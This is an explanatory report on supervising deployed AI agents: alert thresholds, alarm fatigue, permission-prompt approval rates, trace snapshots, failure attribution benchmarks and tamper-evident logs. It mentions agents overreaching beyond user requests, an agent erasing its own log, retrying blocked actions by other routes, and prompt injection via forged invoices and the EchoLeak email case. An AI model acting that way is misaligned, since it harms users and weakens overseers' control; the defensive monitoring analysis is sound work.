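Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, with 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface. The results therefore support including the evidence more strongly than they support any particular way of presenting it.

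### Why nearly every alert can be false

Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and that one action in 10,000 is a critical failure. A monitor catches 95% of critical failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other actions. On an average day it produces

10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alerts

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts

Of about 101 alerts, about one (0.94%) is real. The monitor is accurate on each action, but harmless actions are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. This is the base-rate fallacy, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces to Axelsson's work on security alerts.

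Halting on every alert can still be right, because 0.94% is above the 0.5% threshold for a $100 halt and a $20,000 fraud. The company would spend about $10,100 a day on halts to prevent an average of $19,000 of fraud. If each halt also causes $500 of late-payment harm, the threshold rises to 3%, and the company would lose about $60,600 a day to prevent the same $19,000.

Catching every failure would raise the share of alerts that are real only slightly, to 0.99%. To reach 3% at the original catch rate, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.31%.

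Review time also limits how many alerts a company can handle. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), security analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that speed, 101 alerts a day would take 17 to 34 hours to investigate. If one agent took all 10,000 actions and halted at every alert, it would spend most of the day waiting.

### What happens to alarms in hospitals and security teams

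Alarm fatigue has been a problem in intensive care units for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in a San Francisco hospital's 77 intensive-care beds. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

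Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of dangerous heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. However, 45% of the alarms came from one patient with a weak signal in some of the heart monitor's leads, so the 88.8% figure doesn't describe a typical patient.

Many correct alarms needed no response either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, 12 marked episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, so hospitals could not safely ignore these alarms, even though they made up about 0.3% of the total, a smaller share than in the invoice calculation.

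Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded. They do cite a 2010 death in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and none of the unit's staff recalled hearing them. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. Staff ignored alarms in some of these studies and deliberately disabled them in others.

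In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to measure their responses to more than 1.2 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

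The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. If clinicians simply got used to an alert, responses to six newly introduced reminders would have declined over the following months, but they didn't. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians without experimentally changing the number of reminders, so something else about the clinicians who received more reminders may explain part of the effect. Clinicians are also often right to override a reminder.

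In security operations centres, where analysts review signs of possible attacks, an even smaller share of alerts are real. The survey that discusses Axelsson's work cites one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts view these alarms and concluded that tools should produce interpretable, meaningful alarms that people can act on quickly.

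### How people answer an agent's permission prompts

Coding agents provide closer evidence, because many ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe.

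Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people notice dangerous prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the commands through its auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. That model blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only 6 commands that the model missed, so using both would have raised the number caught to 943.

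Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for several of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Independent surveys have found similar results, though they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

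In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent generated, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

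Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 cases and uninformative prompts to 31.

### What carries over from hospitals to agents

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any rare failure, and the finding about repeated alerts probably applies to AI agents too. An invoice agent's monthly alert about the same harmless mismatch is much like a reminder that a clinician has already dismissed for the same patient.

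The effect of habit is less certain. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over months, but Anthropic's testers did worse within a single session. Both results could hold if people tire during a rapid series of prompts and recover between sessions. Another possible explanation for the testers' decline is that those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

A nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the patient, but someone who receives an invoice alert may have only the message and the records the agent used, so the alert has to provide an independent way to check it. Unlike heart monitor readings, invoices can also be forged to deceive whoever reads them.

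The biggest difference from hospitals is that an agent can halt while it waits for someone to respond. A patient may die within minutes if nobody answers a heart alarm. If the invoice agent halts before it sends the alert, an unanswered alert delays payments but doesn't let the fraudulent one through.

### Fewer and better-sorted alerts

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of false alarms. Many of the false alarms in Drew and colleagues' study came from interference in some of the heart monitor's leads while another lead showed a normal rhythm, so they recommend using all the leads. Similarly, the invoice harness could check a mismatched account against any change of bank that staff have already confirmed with the supplier.

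Checking flagged actions a second time also helps. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, then reasons at greater length about the actions the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In the example of 10,000 actions, it would prevent about 810 false halts a day, saving $81,000 at $100 each, while the extra misses would cost about $2,100 a day in fraud. The estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 dangerous actions.

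Repeated alerts can be grouped by cause. If a supplier's new invoice template triggers 60 mismatches, one alert can list all 60. But a forged invoice could go unnoticed in such a group, so the harness should leave out any invoice that differs from the others, such as one with a different new account, and flag it separately. Grouping also can't help with unfamiliar problems, and over half of the 596 security alerts that *SherAgent* sampled had never occurred before.

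Approving a whole plan instead of each step is another form of grouping. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans, or have more opinions about them. But users who approve a plan in advance can't see problems that arise later, such as a forged invoice the agent opens while carrying out the plan.

Alert tiers reserve interruptions for the most severe failures. The hospital that Drew and colleagues studied already used tiers, and about 85% of its alarms were silent, yet nurses still heard 187 per bed per day. Tiers therefore depend on keeping the top level accurate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, reports that tiers, requiring a reason for overriding an alert, and software that learns which alerts to suppress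 have each proved feasible in single-site studies. Learned suppression would be risky for agents because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect only fatigue rather than a stable preference.

Less urgent alerts can wait for a suitable moment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. The invoice agent could send a daily list of outdated supplier records to the person who maintains them.

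Fewer interruptions don't always lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or denied each action individually. Others first set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit each of four kinds of action.

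The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and because the rules determined which prompts people saw. Still, the results don't support the idea that people use the attention they save to examine the remaining prompts more closely.

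### Halting before the alert

Even when the halt comes first, a careless restart can release the payment that the halt stopped. Such mistakes reduce *e*, the fraction of the damage that a halt prevents, in the earlier threshold, *H*/(*eD*). The table applies three results from the experiments above to a halt that costs $100 and a $20,000 fraud.

| Reviewers perform like | Harmful actions stopped (*e*) | Halting threshold |
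|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the consequence statement | 75.8% | 0.66% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the short description | 45.0% | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3.7% |

With 0.94% of alerts real, halting is worthwhile only in the first case. None of these reviewers had to find one fraud among a hundred false alarms, so the actual thresholds could be higher. Still, the calculation shows that whether an otherwise sound halting rule saves money can depend on how well people review the alerts.

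Restarting after a critical failure should therefore take more than one click. The harness could require the reviewer to record whom they called and which account number the supplier confirmed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a stricter design for phones, in which users can deny a request from a notification on a locked device but cannot approve it. With this design, Priya could use her lock screen to keep the invoice agent halted, but she would have to open the full alert to restart it.

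For less severe failures, the harness can block the action and involve a person only if the problem continues. Auto mode lets the model try another approach after a block, which keeps most false alarms from reaching people. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the model and involves the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Hossain and colleagues also tested blocking without a reviewer. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

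Letting the agent try again is a poor response to a payee mismatch, because under auto mode's limits the invoice agent could try twice more, for example by overwriting the supplier's record, before Priya heard of the problem.

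## Studies of traces: what to record and whether it explains the failure

Priya's alert linked to a context snapshot. She might open it to find out why the agent went wrong, to reverse what it did, or to let it carry on with its queue, and each purpose requires different data.

### What the snapshot should hold

| Item | To explain the failure | To undo its effects | To resume the task |
|---|---|---|---|
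| The model's full input | Shows what the model had to go on | Little use | Best left out |
| Model version and settings | Another version might have acted differently | Little use | Shows whether the agent has changed since |
| Completed tool calls and results | Show where a wrong value entered | List what to reverse | Show which invoices are done |
| Pending tool calls | Show what the agent was attempting | May need cancelling | Need an answer before any retry |
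| Permissions in force | Show why the harness allowed an action | Show which keys to withdraw | Need a fresh check |
| Affected files and records | Show what the agent read | Supply the old values | Reveal later changes |
| The rule that fired | Shows why the agent halted | Little use | Names the problem somebody must clear |
| Time of each event | Gives the order of events | Gives the order for reversal | Shows how old the data is |

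Reviewers need the model's input to explain a failure, but resuming the task from that input is risky. For example, a forged invoice may contain text written to manipulate the model. A reviewer has to see that text, but an agent that restarts from the saved prompt will read it again. The harness should instead resume the task with a new prompt built from the list of finished and unfinished invoices.

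*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. The survey found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving the information agents keep than on governing or recovering it, and it describes rollback as the rarest capability.

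### A snapshot of a payment with an unknown outcome

Under the four-level scheme, a payment that times out only suspends further payments. It still needs a snapshot, because somebody has to find out later whether the money left. The harness could save the following:

| Item | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Time of failure | Thursday, 10:42:37 |
| Rule that fired | Payment call ended without a result: suspend payments |
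| Model and harness | Exact versions of both; temperature at the provider's default |
| Model's input | Link to the full prompt for call 31, including invoice 4502 |
| Pending call | Pay $6,200 to the account ending 5127; payment key 4502-A; sent 10:42:07; no reply after 30 seconds |
| Completed calls | 30, including 9 payments that the bank has confirmed |
| Permissions | Permission 218, to send payments; expires 10:43:30 |
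| Records | Supplier record, version 14, read at 10:41:50; invoice 4502 marked "in progress" |
| Added at 10:43:40 | The bank lists no transfer with key 4502-A so far |
| Still unknown | Whether the bank received the request |

The model's input explains little about this failure, because the model chose a correct payment and the reply was lost. The most useful entry in the trace is the payment key, which lets staff ask the bank about this specific transfer. The harness adds the bank's answer as a new entry with its own timestamp, so that nobody mistakes it for information the agent had when it sent the payment.

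The supplier record's version number lets the harness check whether the record has changed before a later restart. If the record has reached version 15 by then, the harness should repeat the payee check before it releases anything.

### Saving the record before the action

Like a fail-stop processor, the harness should save its record as it works, so that a crash can't erase it. This means keeping a running log and following the same order for every commit action:

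1. Write down the intended call, its key and the old value of any record it will change.
2. Wait until the storage confirms the entry.
3. Send the call.
4. Write down the result.

If the harness crashes between the second and fourth steps, the log contains a call without a result, so the restarted harness checks the payment's status with the bank. Logging a payment that never went out adds only one lookup, but without an entry, a $20,000 loss could go unnoticed.

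If the storage doesn't confirm the entry, the harness should refuse the payment. A full disk would then stop all payments, so the disk needs its own alert.

Wang separates two properties that recovery depends on, resumable calls and durable records. An interface that lets an agent resume a call doesn't help if a crash has erased the call's identity. In Wang's tests, each property raised the recovery rate by 100 percentage points under the failure it was meant for. The effect is this large partly because of how the tests were designed, since an agent can't recover information that nobody saved.

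The log should also include the harness's own decisions. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that records permission decisions along with tool events and keeps traces for replay. Without such records, a company may see that a payment went out but not know which rule allowed it.

### A consistent picture of several agents

Suppose one agent reads invoices and passes them to a second agent, which pays them. If the harness saves the first agent's state just before it sends invoice 4502 and the second agent's state just after the invoice arrives, the invoice appears in both queues. If the harness saves the first agent's state after the invoice is sent and the second agent's state before it arrives, the invoice appears in neither. After a restart from these snapshots, the second agent could pay the supplier twice or not at all.

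Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, gave an algorithm that avoids both errors without stopping the system. It uses a special message called a marker:

1. Any agent can begin. It saves its own state and sends a marker to every agent it sends messages to, before sending them anything else.
2. An agent that receives its first marker saves its own state and sends markers in the same way.
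3. After saving its state, each agent also saves any message that arrives from another agent before that agent's marker does. These messages were in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from each agent that sends it messages.

For example, the paying agent starts by saving its empty queue and sending a marker. The reading agent sends invoice 4502 before it receives the marker, then saves its state and sends a marker back. The paying agent receives the invoice before the returning marker and saves it as a message in transit, so the snapshot contains the invoice exactly once.

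The algorithm assumes that messages between two agents arrive in the order sent and that none get lost. It may also record a state that the system was never in, although it could have been.

Banks don't send markers, so the harness still has to look up transfers separately. The algorithm is also unnecessary after a full halt, because nothing is changing by then. It is most useful for regular backups while agents are working, or when one group of agents halts while others that exchange messages with it keep running.

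### Why a replay may turn out differently

A harness can play back a run by showing each recorded input and output in order. This reproduces the run exactly but can't show what the agent would have done with a different invoice. To find that out, a reviewer has to change the invoice in the saved input and run the model again, and the model may answer differently even when the input is the same.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) could not set it for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*.

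Even with random word choice switched off, results can differ between runs because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. In a common number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A busy server may add numbers in a different order, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. The provider may also have replaced the model, and the tools may return new data.

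A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer runs the saved input 20 times and the invoice agent pays the forger in 14 runs. If the reviewer then removes a note from the forged invoice and the agent pays the forger in only one of 20 runs, the note probably contributed to the failure. If the agent had paid the forger in only one of the 20 original runs, the failure would look more like chance, and a fixed rule in the harness would be a better remedy than a new prompt. The reruns need a simulated bank so that they don't send real money.

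### Whether a log reveals the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the cause of a failure in a log. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that answer research questions. Software assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

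For each run, three experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The experts spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. People can therefore often trace a failure from a log, but slowly and with considerable doubt.

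GPT-4o did much worse. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. It was best at finding the exact step when it judged one step at a time, but it still succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The diagnoses were more useful taken together. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, and all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. A company might likewise use a month of individually unreliable diagnoses to learn which part of its invoice system fails most often.

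### The best results since

Newer methods reorganise the log before they look for the cause. Bakish and colleagues use one model to turn the log into a graph that shows which steps reused earlier results. A second model starts near the visible failure and works backwards, checking each link against the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds such a graph, marks suspicious steps, and prompts a model to identify which correction would have saved the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activity to score each step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models find the cause without such help.

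| Method | Runs from Who&When | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best simple methods with GPT-4o | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus 5 | Software-assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus 5 | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, trained network | Magentic-One | – | 33.3% |
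| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 4.8 without help | Magentic-One | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The last row's percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 runs. Opus 4.8 would then have got the step right in 11 of them, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

Accuracy in finding the exact step that caused a failure has risen a lot since 2025, but the best methods still miss it in nearly half of all cases, and more often in long runs. A company that relied on them might tighten its payee check when the fault was an outdated supplier record.

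The scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 runs. According to *CatchBench* (2026), researchers injected errors into these runs. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and the network that Jin and colleagues trained on other runs from the collection reached 91.4%. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a network can learn what a particular collection's errors look like. Jin and colleagues' method, when trained on different data, found the exact step in only a third of Magentic-One's natural failures.

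An imperfect diagnosis can still help an agent improve. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for later tasks, accuracy on those tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs. Without the input, a reviewer can't tell whether the invoice agent misread an account number or was given a wrong one.

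Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failures that also records each step's full input, raw tool logs, the agents' configuration and the system's design. They then removed parts of the record to measure how much each part contributes to their best trace-only method.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or design | 57% | 23% |
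| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Inputs made the largest difference to finding the exact step, which supports saving the model's full input even though it is the bulkiest and most sensitive part of the trace. Letting the diagnosing model rerun the system to test possible causes raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work of preserving a runnable copy.

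These figures come from tests where the model also had the correct final answer. Without it, exact-step accuracy with the full trace fell to 26.1%. Someone investigating a payee mismatch also lacks the correct answer at first, because they don't yet know which account is genuine.

How a trace is laid out also matters. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4's exact-step accuracy on the software-assembled systems rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it already inferred most of the structure.

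Part of the remaining error may come from how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On the software-assembled systems, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the model named it in at most 14.3%. This method needs access to a model's internals, which providers of the strongest models don't usually offer.

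### When a failure has more than one cause

Some wrong answers may reflect disputed labels. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined part of Who&When and found 14 cases with uncertain labels. GPT-5 matched the labeled step in these cases only 7% of the time. If an agent tries a task twice and makes a different mistake each time, no single step explains the failure.

The benchmarks also assign blame differently. Suppose one agent misreads an account number and a second agent, whose job is to check it, misses the error. A company would want to fix both mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' definition treats the misreading as decisive because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, since the system could still have recovered until the check failed.

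*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares models' answers with several experts' views instead of one official answer. It finds that models do well on this measure when researchers sample each model several times.

A ranked list of steps that may have caused the failure is more useful here than a single answer. On one of the systems in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Jin and colleagues' network ranked the right step first in 35.7% of cases and among its top five in 78.0%. Someone who reads those five steps can save much of the time needed to read the full log.

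All these tests start from runs already known to have failed, and most concern research questions or programming. They don't measure how well anyone would diagnose a failed payment that looked successful, which a diagnostic tool might wrongly report as fine.

### What an incident report needs

When an agent causes harm, investigators outside the company may also need the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes into three groups and identify what information would test each.

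*System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions or a harness that doesn't check the age of supplier records. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, such as a forged invoice. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, such as failing to compare two account numbers. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and don't assume the agent has a human-like mind. One incident can involve all three.

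They recommend that a report include by default:

- a redacted activity log, or the parts of it that aren't sensitive
- the exact model and system version, with links to public documentation
- settings needed to reconstruct the incident, such as temperature and random seeds
- each tool's version, what it lets the agent do, what access it requires and what user data it collects

Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep further records and give them to investigators on request. These include complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, a history of changes to the system, and each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For a severe incident, investigators may also need secure access to the same version of the model.

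Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. The right repair depends on whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the public accounts leave out the logs.

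The model's written reasoning could help decide between them. Ezell and colleagues count it as evidence for all three groups of causes, but caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. A reviewer should therefore check it against the tool calls.

### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit its own log could erase the evidence of a failure, either by mistake or because it followed forged instructions. The harness should write the log to separate storage, using credentials that the agent doesn't have and that allow adding entries but not changing or deleting them.

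Hash chaining makes later tampering visible. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. Each log entry *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If somebody changes the fifth entry, its fingerprint and all later fingerprints change.

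An intruder with full control of the storage could recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the company should send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to another system every few minutes. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

Passwords and bank keys should never enter the log, because anyone who stole the log could use them to make payments. The harness can record a label such as "payment key 7" instead of the key itself. It should also scan tool outputs for credentials before logging them, since an error message may contain one. If a credential still reaches the log, the company has to replace it, because someone may have copied it before the entry was deleted.

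Removing too much information from a log can make it useless. If the harness blanks out every account number, a reviewer can't see that two of them differ. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as "account A" and "account B", keeps the difference visible.

Removing an old entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, so the harness can store sensitive text elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the log. It should add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the text is an eight-digit account number, anyone with the log could find it by trying all 100 million possibilities. Once the company deletes the text and the random number, the chain still verifies, but nobody can work out the account number from the fingerprint.

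### How much to keep, and for how long

Traces need a manageable amount of storage if the harness avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Suppose each of 100 tool calls adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt. Saving the full prompt every time would take about 10 million tokens, while saving only the additions would take 200,000. The harness can rebuild any prompt from the additions if it also records when it shortens a long conversation and what it removes.

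Privacy is harder to protect, because a full trace holds suppliers' bank details, contracts and staff emails in one place. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when somebody opens an investigation. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. They also suggest longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases.

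Thirty days would be too short for the invoice agent, because a supplier with 60-day payment terms may not complain about a missing payment until after the log is deleted. The company could keep full inputs for 120 days, which leaves time for a complaint and an investigation. It could keep a short ledger of payments, keys and confirmations for several years, subject to any legal minimum, since the ledger contains far less personal information and staff need it to recover money.

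## Observation of deployed systems: how errors go unseen

The diagnostic tests all began with runs already known to have failed, but in deployed systems an error can last for weeks before anyone thinks to open the trace.

### Errors that the software had already signalled

Conventional software has a longer record of such failures than agents do. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

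In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but its error-handling code responded incorrectly. This happened in only 25% of the less serious failures.

| What the error-handling code did | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| Contained an unfinished "to do" note | 2% |
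| Failed in a way that any test running the code would expose | 23% |
| Failed in a case that the developers had not foreseen | 34% |
| Nothing wrong (the failure had another cause) | 8% |

In one HBase failure, the system was splitting a table that had grown too large. It deleted the old table's entry, and then the split failed. The error handler only logged the error and carried on, so the data was lost. In an HDFS failure, the developers had meant to shut a server down only if its software version was wrong, but their code caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the central server brought down every data server. Carrying on wrongly was about three times as common as halting needlessly, though needless halts were frequent enough to matter.

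Another HDFS case resembles an agent that reports on itself. A client machine with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupted. The central server accepted these reports without checking the stored copies and marked good data as unrecoverable for everyone.

Of the 198 failures, 76% produced explicit error messages, but these were mixed in with many other log messages. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures, using the smallest workload that would trigger each one, the median failure still printed 824 log messages. By the definition used here, a failure is silent if nobody reads the error message it logs.

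The sample excluded errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the 92% doesn't show that error handlers usually fail. It does suggest that the error handler is the first place to look when a minor error has become a disaster.

### Health checks that pass while users suffer

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud service that monitoring did not report. They define a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system (a person or another program) finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitoring reports it as healthy. In their experience, gray failures cause most cloud incidents, although they give no count.

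In one kind of incident, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The failure detector still received heartbeats, because a program on the same physical computer collected them locally and forwarded them. The detector never used the connection that had broken, so nothing happened until the customer complained.

Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. An Azure storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that distributed work, which kept sending it data. The server crashed, rebooted and received more data. Eventually the reboots triggered a detector, which removed the server. The remaining servers then had more work and began to fail in the same way.

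Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one, sending probes that imitate real use, and combining observations outside the core system. The invoice agent's tools might all respond normally even though the bank rejects the payments an hour later. The company could have the agent pay one cent into a company account each morning and have a separate program check that it arrives. This would expose a broken payment path but not a wrong account number for one supplier.

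### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. The assistant uses models from eight providers, stores notes and sends its owner digests through messaging apps. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour.

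Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, comprising at least 28 separate silent failures, in which the system was failing while all automated indicators stayed green. Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although one outage in the collection lasted nine hours. Code bugs tended to surface quickly. The failures that went unnoticed longest involved permissions, deployment and the links between components, where no tests ran.

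The evidence has serious limits. Wu owns the system and sorted the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. No independent reviewer repeated the sorting, though the incident reports are public. The figures come from one system, so they can't be read as rates for agents in general.

Wu selected incidents for their silence, so these incidents also can't show what share of all failures is silent. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 51% of 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components as silent. Operators took 4.2 days on average to detect the silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. But 53 of the reports came from unnamed companies, so outsiders can't check them. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, found a similar share, 53%, but in only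 36 public incidents. Larger collections may not settle the question soon, because public databases record what happened between people and systems unevenly, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an analysis of 695 incidents.

Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

| Class | Incidents | Example from Wu's system | Invoice equivalent |
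|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool that behaves differently on a Mac stopped the monitoring script for seven days | The payee check works on the developer's laptop and crashes on the company's server |
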